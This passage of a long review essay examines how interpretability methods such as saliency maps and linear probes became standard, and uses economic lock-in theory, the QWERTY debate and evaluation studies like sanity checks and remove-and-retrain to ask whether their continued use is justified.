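# How interpretability techniques became standard, and what early lock-in costs safety research

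## How a research method becomes standard, and what lock-in means

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Much of the interest in it comes from people who work on AI safety, because a model's behaviour often doesn't reveal its cause. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may depend on a concept of toxicity inside the model or merely on the mention of some demographic group. Either kind of model could pass the same test, but the two would behave differently on requests that nobody had tried.

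Since about 2013, researchers have relied heavily on four methods for producing such explanations: saliency maps, linear probes, activation patching and dictionary learning. Each became a standard tool and met serious criticism after it had spread. Researchers may have kept using them because they worked, or because everyone else already did. Economists have studied the same question for typewriters, railways and video recorders, under the name of lock-in.

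### Inside a network, without an answer key

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the results and passes on a new list. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number it holds for a particular input is its activation. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 turns the inputs 3 and 4 into 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Most networks then apply a simple rule, such as replacing negative results with zero.

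Most language models use a design called the transformer, which keeps one list of numbers for each word or word fragment in the text. A transformer layer typically has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, for example from a noun to a pronoun that refers to it. The second is a block of neurons that processes each position separately.

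Anyone with access to the model can print out all of these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that developers design the training process and leave the capabilities to emerge from it. Nobody therefore has a blueprint of the finished system, and its visible components don't supply one. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Attention heads are polysemantic too, and some representations seem to span several layers.

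A network also does not have to solve a problem the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also describe a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only afterwards.

The fish example shows why explanations are hard to check. A person can check the label "fish" by looking at the photograph, but if an explanation attributes that label to the shape of the fin, there is no list of the classifier's true reasons to check it against. The explanation may convince a reader simply because a person would have looked at the fin, and in the anglers' case that reader would be partly wrong. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the network computes. Researchers can test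 this only indirectly, by checking whether the explanation predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs or whether altering the supposed cause alters the output.

Indirect tests leave researchers a lot of room for choice. Mueller and colleagues complain that most interpretability studies use ad hoc evaluations, which makes it difficult to compare techniques or measure progress. Davies and Khakzar (2024) write in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that there is no generally accepted procedure even for deciding which neurons to study.

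A saliency map gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part affected the output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the network with the corresponding activation from another run to see how the output changes. Dictionary learning rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction represents one recognisable property of the input.

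These methods answer different questions, so the popularity of one doesn't necessarily mean that another has failed. Davies and Khakzar write that "interpretation" mostly meant saliency methods until large general-purpose models arrived, and that it has since more often meant the study of internal mechanisms. They link the shift to a change in what researchers wanted to know.

### Arthur's model of adoption

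A researcher who has no reliable score for ranking methods will probably choose one that has working code, that reviewers recognise, and that has earlier results to compare with. All of these improve as more people use the method, a pattern economists call increasing returns to adoption. W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that under such conditions chance events can commit an economy to one technology, which need not be the best.

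The earlier working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes the same mechanics. In its model, two kinds of adopter arrive one at a time, in random order and in equal numbers. Each permanently adopts whichever of two technologies is worth more to them at that moment. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price.

As an example, the technologies could be two research methods, A and B. One group of researchers values A at 10 and B at 8, and a second group values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier user of a method adds 0.5 to its value for the next researcher.

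| Earlier users of A | Earlier users of B | First group: value of A / B | Second group: value of A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 / 8 | 8 / 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 13 / 10 | 11 / 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 14 / 10 | 12 / 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 14.5 / 10 | 12.5 / 12 |

If *a* earlier researchers use A and *b* use B, a researcher in the second group abandons their natural preference for B when 8 + 0.5*a* is greater than 10 + 0.5*b*, which happens when *a* − *b* is greater than 4. At a lead of exactly four, they are indifferent. Once A leads by five, every newcomer of either kind chooses A, which widens the lead further. The same holds for B if it leads by five.

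Until one side gets that far ahead, the lead rises and falls at random, as if decided by coin tosses. Arthur uses the theory of random walks to show that it eventually reaches one limit or the other with probability one. With the numbers above, and if indifferent researchers stay with their first preference, this takes 25 adoptions on average, and each method has an even chance of winning. If A starts with a lead of two users, perhaps the staff of the laboratory that invented it, its chance rises to seven in ten.

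Reversing lock-in is much harder. Once A leads by 25 users, even B's natural supporters gain 10.5 more from A than from B. B would win them back only if its value on its own merits rose from 10 to more than 20.5. This is why Arthur expected small subsidies to have no effect after lock-in.

So far nobody has made a bad choice, since neither method is better for everyone. In Arthur's second version of the model, adopters settle on the technology that is worth less in the long run. The economic historian Puffert reproduces its figures in *Path Dependence*. Technology A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first adopter takes A, and so does everyone after, so B never gets a user. B would have matched A if each had 30 adopters. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, while B would have been worth 31 with the same number.

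The model fits research methods only loosely. A scientist can use two methods in the same paper, whereas adopters in Arthur's model cannot change their first choice. The benefits of additional users may also run out, because the thousandth user adds little once a good software library and a tutorial exist. Arthur allows that competing technologies can share a market if the gains level off. Users of a research method also publish its failures, and popularity attracts critics, which works against lock-in.

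### The keyboard dispute

The best-known supposed case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Early typewriters jammed when their metal typebars struck in quick succession, and the inventor Christopher Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. Paul David (1985) writes in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the layout was still far from secure at the start of the 1880s. The United States had only slightly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs with no typebars to jam were appearing.

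According to David, touch typing made QWERTY the standard. It arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Typists learned the layout that offices already had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Retraining typists was expensive and converting machines was getting cheaper, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY too, although they had no engineering reason to. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the gains from retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard reportedly covered the cost within ten days of full-time work.

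*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined those typing experiments and found virtually no support for the claim that QWERTY is inferior. Puffert agrees that the dramatic figures came from dubious experiments. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most, though the usability researcher Donald Norman has estimated about 10 percent. Either way, Puffert accepts that retraining would cost more than it returned. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who taught touch typing, so the account of how QWERTY won is better supported than the claim that its victory did great harm.

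The general objection is that a standard's persistence does not prove it is inferior. People may keep an old standard because it is as good as the alternatives, or because the improvement would be too small to justify switching. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three cases. An early choice can persist and do no harm. It can turn out worse than an alternative whose merits nobody could have known at the time, which is regrettable but not a mistake. Or it can persist even though people knew, or could have known, that a better option was available and worth the effort of switching. Only the third case is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it happens often.

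It may not be as rare as they suppose. Puffert points to the small coal wagons that British railways used until the mid-twentieth century. Research he cites suggests that modern wagons, under the railways' own control, would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of them were replaced. Replacement followed nationalisation after the Second World War. Whether the case meets the strictest standard depends on what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier, which nobody had worked out.

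People know less about the merits of a research method when they adopt it than they do about those of a keyboard or a wagon. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model of this situation by Robin Cowan. In the model, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces the uncertainty about how good it is, while the neglected rival remains a gamble. A planner who funded trials of the neglected option might avoid lock-in to a worse technology, but individuals who must bear the cost themselves have less reason to try it. An untested interpretability method is a similar gamble for a young researcher who needs a publication.

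### Benchmarks and the narrowing of machine learning

Machine learning as a whole has had trusted scores for decades, in the form of benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of a prediction problem, a dataset with a standard split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Koch and Peterson's sociological history, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), traces the practice to the US defence research agency DARPA, which began awarding speech-recognition money by competition in the mid-1980s. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system narrowly beat a rule-based one that embodied an older theory of AI. It won decisively the following year.

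Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. Work on the other main approaches stayed roughly level, so its share of the fast-growing field shrank. This was partly because, where publication depends on a record score, slightly modifying the current record-holder is the safest career choice. Koch and Peterson also credit benchmarks with much of the field's speed, and they assign a large role to graphics chips, big datasets and corporate money.

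The dominance of neural networks is weaker evidence of lock-in than the word "monoculture" suggests. They took over because they were far more accurate, and benchmarks measured accuracy. But the field lost ground on qualities the benchmarks left out. Papers used to print learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so favor methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced them. Explainability suffered in the same way, and interpretability research is partly an attempt to recover it.

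Interpretability could not simply copy AI's benchmark system, because a benchmark needs a dataset with correct answers and nobody has the correct explanations. Its range of methods can still narrow. Koch and Peterson write that in the decades before benchmarks, AI had no way to settle its disputes, camps formed around prominent leaders, and impressive demonstrations on toy problems served as evidence. Interpretability researchers can at least experiment directly on the models they study, but a field without an agreed test can still settle on a method for poor reasons and be slow to notice.

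### A test for lock-in

In research, lock-in means that people keep using a method because others use it, even though a better one is available for the same purpose. Showing that any of the four interpretability methods is locked in requires answering four questions, since lasting popularity alone is not enough evidence.

1. When did the method spread? A flaw in a technique that few people use costs little.
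2. When did strong contrary evidence appear? An example is a random-network control, in which researchers apply the method to an untrained or scrambled network and find that it still yields convincing results. Before such evidence exists, continued use may be unlucky but is hard to call a mistake.
3. What alternative existed for the same purpose? A rival that answers another question doesn't count. A plainer technique that does the same job does, and so does the original method with a control added.
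4. When did practice change? The method need not disappear. Routine use of a control or of a simple baseline (an easier method tried on the same task) is a change, and so is a narrower claim about what the results mean.

The relevant delay starts once both the evidence against a method and an alternative to it are available, and ends when practice changes. Some delay is normal because researchers need time to read a critical paper, repeat its experiments and finish current projects. A long delay makes lock-in a serious possibility, but it could also have other causes, such as an alternative that needed too many resources to run or a critique that applied only to some uses. The case for lock-in is stronger if researchers kept using the old method for reasons that depend on its popularity, such as existing software or the need to compare results with earlier papers.

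## 2013–2026: Saliency maps spread, fail some tests and stay in use

Researchers usually display a saliency map as a heat map laid over the input, with the brightest colours on the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The method spread after 2013, and by 2018 there was strong evidence that some versions did not do what their users assumed. Yet in a small 2026 survey of people who use explanation tools, the wider family of methods that includes saliency maps was still the most common choice. Whether this is lock-in depends on the version and the task, because some versions did much worse in tests than others.

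### Gradients, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

An image classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measured how much the score for a label would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This rate of change is the gradient. If S is the score for "dog" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's value on the map is

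|∂S / ∂xᵢ|

A toy classifier that scores two-pixel images as S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ would have a saliency map with the values 3 and 2. In a real network, the gradient differs between images, so each map describes the network only for inputs very close to one image.

Computing the map takes a single backward pass, a calculation that every deep-learning package already performs during training. Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their error rate was 46.4 percent with five guesses per image. The winning system's was 29.9 percent, but it was trained on the locations of objects, while theirs was trained only on labels.

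Raw gradient maps look grainy, and several later methods produce cleaner pictures. Guided Backprop (2014) throws away negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. SmoothGrad (2017) adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages their maps.

Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network, the usual design for images at the time, contains grids of neurons, and all the neurons in one grid respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the last layer of such grids and gave each grid k a weight αₖ, which is the average gradient of the label's score over all positions in that grid. With Aᵏᵢⱼ as the activation of grid k at position (i, j), the map's value there is

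max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose one grid responds to ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "dog", while another responds to wheels and has a weight of −1. Where the ear grid's activation is 4 and the wheel grid's is 1, the map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. Where the activations are 1 and 3, the sum is −2.5, which the map shows as zero. Grad-CAM worked on existing networks without changing them. An earlier technique, CAM, made similar maps but required a redesigned and retrained network, whose error rate was about three percentage points higher.

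Integrated gradients address a different problem, which is that the gradient can miss an input that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 it is flat, so the gradient is 0 and a gradient map would mark x as irrelevant. But x is the only input, and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

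Their remedy is to choose a neutral starting input x′, often a black image, and move from it to the real input x in a straight line, adding up the gradients on the way. (They call x′ a baseline, though it has nothing to do with comparing a method with a simpler one.) The score for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, x′ = 0 and the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½, and the score is (2 − 0) × ½ = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0). The scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. In practice, the software computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the path.

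The scores depend heavily on the starting image. If it is black, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel in the photograph, so those pixels score zero however much the network relies on them.

### Cheap, visual and hard to check

All of these methods work on a network that somebody else has trained and produce a picture that a reader can understand at a glance. Selvaraju and colleagues published their code and an online demonstration. Free libraries then reduced the work to a few lines of code. LIME changes an input in many random ways and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Both also work on text and tables. Captum, which Facebook developed for PyTorch, provides gradients, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients through one interface.

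There were also persuasive demonstrations. In a well-known 2016 example, LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, which is the kind of mistake people hope an explanation will catch.

Researchers lacked a way to tell a good map from a bad one. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that no experiment they could think of could separate faults in the map from faults in the model or artefacts of altering the image. So they listed properties that any sensible method should have, such as completeness, and derived a method called integrated gradients from them. But the properties did not settle which method to use. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input that reached 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that it was "somewhat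 subjective" to prefer one answer. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their claims that the method was unique, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) supplies new sets of properties that do single it out.

There was no agreed test for saliency maps, so their appearance counted for a lot. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that visual appeal had often guided the design of new methods. A map that outlines a dog looks like a good explanation of the label "dog", but software that cannot recognize dogs can also produce that outline.

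### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues tested this worry with two experiments. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the input, which took 17 steps for their ImageNet network. After each step, they drew a new map and compared it with the original. Randomizing the weights erased what the network had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed.

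In the second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might carry the label "shirt". They trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of these labels. It could only guess the labels of new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map to get a sharper picture. In the first experiment their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, standard image-processing software that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

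Integrated gradients gave mixed results. Almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues began randomising the model's weights, the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and their correlation with the original map dropped to zero. But when the signs were ignored, the old and new maps remained similar, and a person could still make out the photographed bird in the new map. This is because the method multiplies an averaged gradient by the difference between the image and a starting image. If the starting image is black, the photograph shows through even when the gradients are noise.

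Grad-CAM's pass was also imperfect, because on one of the four similarity measures its ImageNet maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues called their work a stepping stone towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues had already pointed out that Guided Backprop's maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical on a photograph containing both animals. They nevertheless combined Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM alone was too blurry to show details such as stripes.

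In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. If a photograph contains a single object, maps of a trained network and a random one may both follow that object's outline, so their similarity doesn't show that the method ignores the network. They therefore built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. This evidence gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

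The objection weakens the general claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the model, but it doesn't make the method reliable for ordinary photographs. If the maps of a trained and a random network look the same on the images a user cares about, the user can't learn from them what the trained network has learned. A map can also be sensitive to the network's weights, and so pass the test, but still be wrong.

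### Removing pixels and retraining

An older way to check a saliency map was to delete the pixels it ranked highest and see whether the classifier got worse. But a classifier can get worse simply because it was never trained on photographs with deleted pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. Accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the classifier's unfamiliarity with altered photographs, since the remaining tenth of the pixels was enough to train a decent classifier.

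Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore retrains the network every time. It removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains five new networks from scratch and averages their accuracy. If the ranking is good, this should remove the useful information and make the new networks much less accurate. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of saliency methods on three datasets, which required 540 altered sets of images. The figures below are for photographs of food (Food 101) and birds (Birdsnap) with 90 percent of the pixels removed.

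| How the removed pixels were chosen | Accuracy on Food 101 (%) | Accuracy on Birdsnap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| At random | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Guided Backprop | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| Gradient | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| SmoothGrad of gradients | 83.1 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad with squared values | 8.3 | 12.4 |

Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad, whose maps people often prefer because they look less noisy, did even worse. But a version of SmoothGrad that squares the values before averaging them did far better than chance.

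The basic methods failed partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, which treated pixels with strong negative scores as unimportant. When they squared the scores first, which removes the sign, all three methods did better than random, but only slightly. Simonyan and colleagues had ignored the sign from the start, so the gradient result in the table doesn't quite apply to their maps.

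Squaring was also the default in SmoothGrad's published code, although the paper that introduced the method did not describe squaring. Free software can spread flawed methods, but in this case anyone who downloaded the code and kept the default settings got a much better method than anyone who programmed it from the paper.

Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. Later work did, using the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset because the repeated retraining takes a lot of computation. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and again in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). In the 2021 paper, networks lost no accuracy until 70 percent of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or Guided Backprop had been removed.

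But Grad-CAM may have done well partly because its maps are smooth. In the 2021 experiment, smoothing a rival method's map raised that method's result to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in the test towards blurry maps. The test also doesn't measure the original network directly, since every accuracy figure comes from a new one. Grad-CAM's good results are encouraging, but they don't establish that its maps are faithful.

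Google employees had invented integrated gradients, and Google employees also ran the randomisation and retraining tests. Been Kim co-authored SmoothGrad and both critical papers. The continued use of saliency maps therefore cannot be explained by a laboratory protecting its own methods from criticism.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The demonstration with wolves and snow suggests that maps can reveal when a network relies on an irrelevant feature. In the published experiments, though, researchers usually knew what that feature was. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined how well such explanations work when the user doesn't know.

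The researchers created defective networks on purpose. In one case they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a network learning to estimate age could rely on the tag instead of the bones. In other cases the cue was stripes or a blurred background. To confirm the defect, they added the cue to images the network had placed in another category. They counted a network as defective if the cue switched its answer to the category associated with that cue more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if every cue did so less than 10 percent of the time.

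They then compared maps using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. They tested four methods: gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop. When the X-ray contained the tag and the network relied on it, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so they did point to a visible cue. None of the methods worked reliably with the blurred background.

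The maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. In a dog-breed task, gradient maps scored 0.76 against the ideal tag-only map for a normal network and 0.71 for the defective one. A user could not have told from a highlighted tag which network had the defect.

A user who doesn't suspect the tag may have only tagless images to look at. On these, the maps of defective and normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except Guided Backprop, which scored 0.64 to 0.75. On the scale above, 0.32 to 0.42 counts as weak similarity or slightly more, so the defect did alter most of the maps. But someone checking a new product has no normal version of the network to compare it with, and a somewhat different heat map of a hand would give them no reason to suspect a tag.

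The study's 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, saw explanations of a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. For a defective classifier, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people warier but did not lead them to reject the classifier, and the median was still 3 when the researchers warned them about possible cues. Only TCAV lowered the median to 2, and only after a warning. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names in advance.

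*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations in the same situation and concludes, more mildly, that some explanations may detect unknown cues. The human results are harder to dismiss, because a difference between maps is useful only if somebody notices it and interprets it correctly.

### What the theorems rule out

Experiments cover particular networks, so a method that fails on those might still work on others. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) proved a more general limit for methods that are both complete, in the sense defined above, and linear. Linear roughly means that when a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For any reasonably flexible class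 of models, a user who relies on such scores to infer how the model would respond to a changed input can do no better than random guessing without strong extra assumptions.

The earlier example shows how this can happen. Take three functions that are all 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2:

| Function | Integrated gradients at x = 2 | Gradient at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 0 | None |
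| x / 2 | 1 | ½ | Output rises |
| min(x, 3 − x) | 1 | −1 | Output falls |

Completeness requires the score to equal the difference between the outputs at 2 and at 0, which is 1 in every row. The score therefore cannot show whether raising x would increase the output, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The plain gradient does show this for small changes, but it assigns x no importance in the first row. Integrated gradients corrects that error but loses the gradient's information about small changes.

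Many users care most about the local question. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know whether a higher income would have helped. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their result to this kind of advice and to detecting spurious cues. But the theorem doesn't imply that the scores are always misleading. Extra assumptions about the model may be justified, and anyone with access to the model can vary the input and see how the output changes.

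A second limit concerns inputs that carry nearly the same information. Suppose two measurements almost always rise and fall together. One trained network may rely on the first, and another, equally accurate, on the second. A faithful ranking has to put a different measurement on top for each network, which makes it unstable, while a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of the networks or leave the pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ranking every input) in this situation, and the proof has passed a computer check.

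The instability is large in practice. *Signal or noise?* compares saliency maps for networks that read electrocardiograms. The networks were trained on the same data for the same task, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. All were accurate, but the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52. The maps may differ because the networks really relied on different parts of the signal, but either way, a map from one network is poor evidence about the heart.

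*Explainable AI needs formalization* makes a similar point about inputs that have no connection to the label. For example, one pixel might record an object's brightness plus the lighting, while another records the lighting alone. A network can recover the object's brightness by subtracting the second pixel from the first. The gradients are 1 and −1, so the two pixels look equally important, although the lighting is unrelated to the label. The map correctly shows that the network uses the second pixel, and misleads only readers who take it to mean that the lighting is related to the label.

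### What researchers and hospitals did

People who design saliency methods changed their practice fairly soon. Within a few years, more than ten other papers had used the retraining test. Designers also began to run the randomisation test on their own new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both report that their maps change when the weights do. But the randomisation test was still not routine across interpretability as a whole. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists saliency methods among several that can produce plausible explanations of random networks, and argues that researchers should compare every finding with results from a randomised network.

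Research attention also moved away from saliency maps. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences, most from 2023 and 2024. About 18 percent were mainly about saliency maps or other scores for inputs, compared with 31 percent on concepts inside networks, including dictionary learning, and 19 percent on "mechanistic interpretability", a name researchers had coined partly to set their work apart from saliency. The categories overlap, and the shares are approximate because human checkers reviewed only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88 percent of them.

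Use looks different from research. Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method, and 24 of 34 (70.6 percent) had used feature attribution, the family that includes saliency maps, SHAP and LIME. This figure excludes nine other respondents who had used only models simple enough to understand directly. Including them lowers the share to 55.8 percent. Of the 34, 24 were academics and only six worked in industry, so the survey is better evidence about university researchers than about companies or hospitals. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer.

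Their reasons for choosing a method fit the account of increasing returns better than the methods they chose do. About 53 percent had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47 percent because it was popular, and 29 percent because rigorous research supported it (they could give several reasons). But the 24 users of feature attribution had used 16 different techniques between them. In Arthur's model of adoption, one technology eventually attracts all new adopters, and nothing like that has happened here. If anything is locked in, it is the general practice of scoring inputs rather than any one technique for doing so.

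Nearly a quarter of respondents had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were, and 44 percent said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, about three quarters said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Some of that help may be real, since a map can prompt a useful idea without being accurate. However, 59 percent had wanted to understand patterns in their data, and the lighting example above shows the risk of using maps for that purpose.

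Saliency maps remain common in medical imaging, where the stakes are higher. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) describes two earlier studies of chest X-rays that gave reasons for caution. In 2021, Arun and colleagues found that the maps reproduced poorly across network designs. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues found that all seven saliency methods they tested, including Grad-CAM, were significantly worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease.

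The comparison with radiologists shows that the maps don't reliably locate disease. They may still be faithful to the network, because a network can reach the right diagnosis from the wrong part of the image, and a faithful map would then differ from the radiologist's outline. Either way, a doctor who treats the bright area as the site of the disease can be misled.

Elangovan and Ting, who work in Singapore's public health system, attribute Grad-CAM's dominance in medical imaging to "historical convention" rather than evidence that it suits the networks in use. They trained three networks, each of a different design, to sort chest X-rays into five categories. They then compared each network's maps from before and after a final round of training, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks had classified correctly both times. For each pair of maps, they divided the area highlighted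 in both by the area highlighted in either, so a score of 1 means the highlighted area did not change.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The network with the most stable explanations differs between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, though both methods descend from Grad-CAM. Only the top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 comes last both times, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the difference when they call it a complete reversal. Stability is also an odd goal here, because the final round of training changed the networks, and a faithful map should change if what the network relies on changes. Elangovan and Ting's practical advice is sounder. The explanations provided by medical devices cleared by the US regulator, the FDA, vary widely, and they want manufacturers to name the saliency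 method in their applications and to repeat the validation if they switch methods.

### Which uses survive

The case against continued use is clearest for Guided Backprop when it is used to explain what a network has learned from ordinary photographs. Evidence that it fails at this has been public since 2018, and the plain gradient and Grad-CAM require no more computation. Using SHAP or integrated gradients to predict the effect of changing an input is also hard to defend, since running the model on the changed input shows the effect directly.

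Treating a normal-looking map as proof that a network has no hidden defect is just as unsafe. This matters most for safety research, where the worrying defects are often ones that nobody has thought of. But the continued use of saliency maps isn't clearly lock-in, because lock-in requires a better method for the same purpose. Adebayo and colleagues found that the two other types of explanation they tested also failed when the cue was unknown, and concluded that the problem might need an entirely different kind of tool.

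The tests don't rule out other uses of saliency maps. Grad-CAM may help a doctor decide where to look first, provided that the doctor then examines the whole image, but only a trial with doctors could show whether it does. A map can also support a suspicion that a network relies on a visible cue. For this, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the cue and computing the map for the label that the cue is supposed to favour. The maps gave false alarms in their study, so a map should be followed by another check. They confirmed that their own networks were defective by pasting the tag onto other X-rays and counting how often the answer changed, and a saliency map can suggest which tag to try in this more direct check.

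## 2016–2023: Linear probes spread and acquire controls

A linear probe produces a percentage, which is easier to compare with a control than the picture a saliency map produces. Language researchers began using probes in about 2015. By 2018 they knew that probes also scored well on untrained networks, and by 2020 they had several ways to account for this. The same weakness reappeared in safety research in December 2022, in a probe designed to detect whether a statement is true.

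### Fitting a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. To make one, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network and saves the activations from one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then fits a separate linear classifier that predicts the label from the saved activations h:

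softmax(Wh + b)

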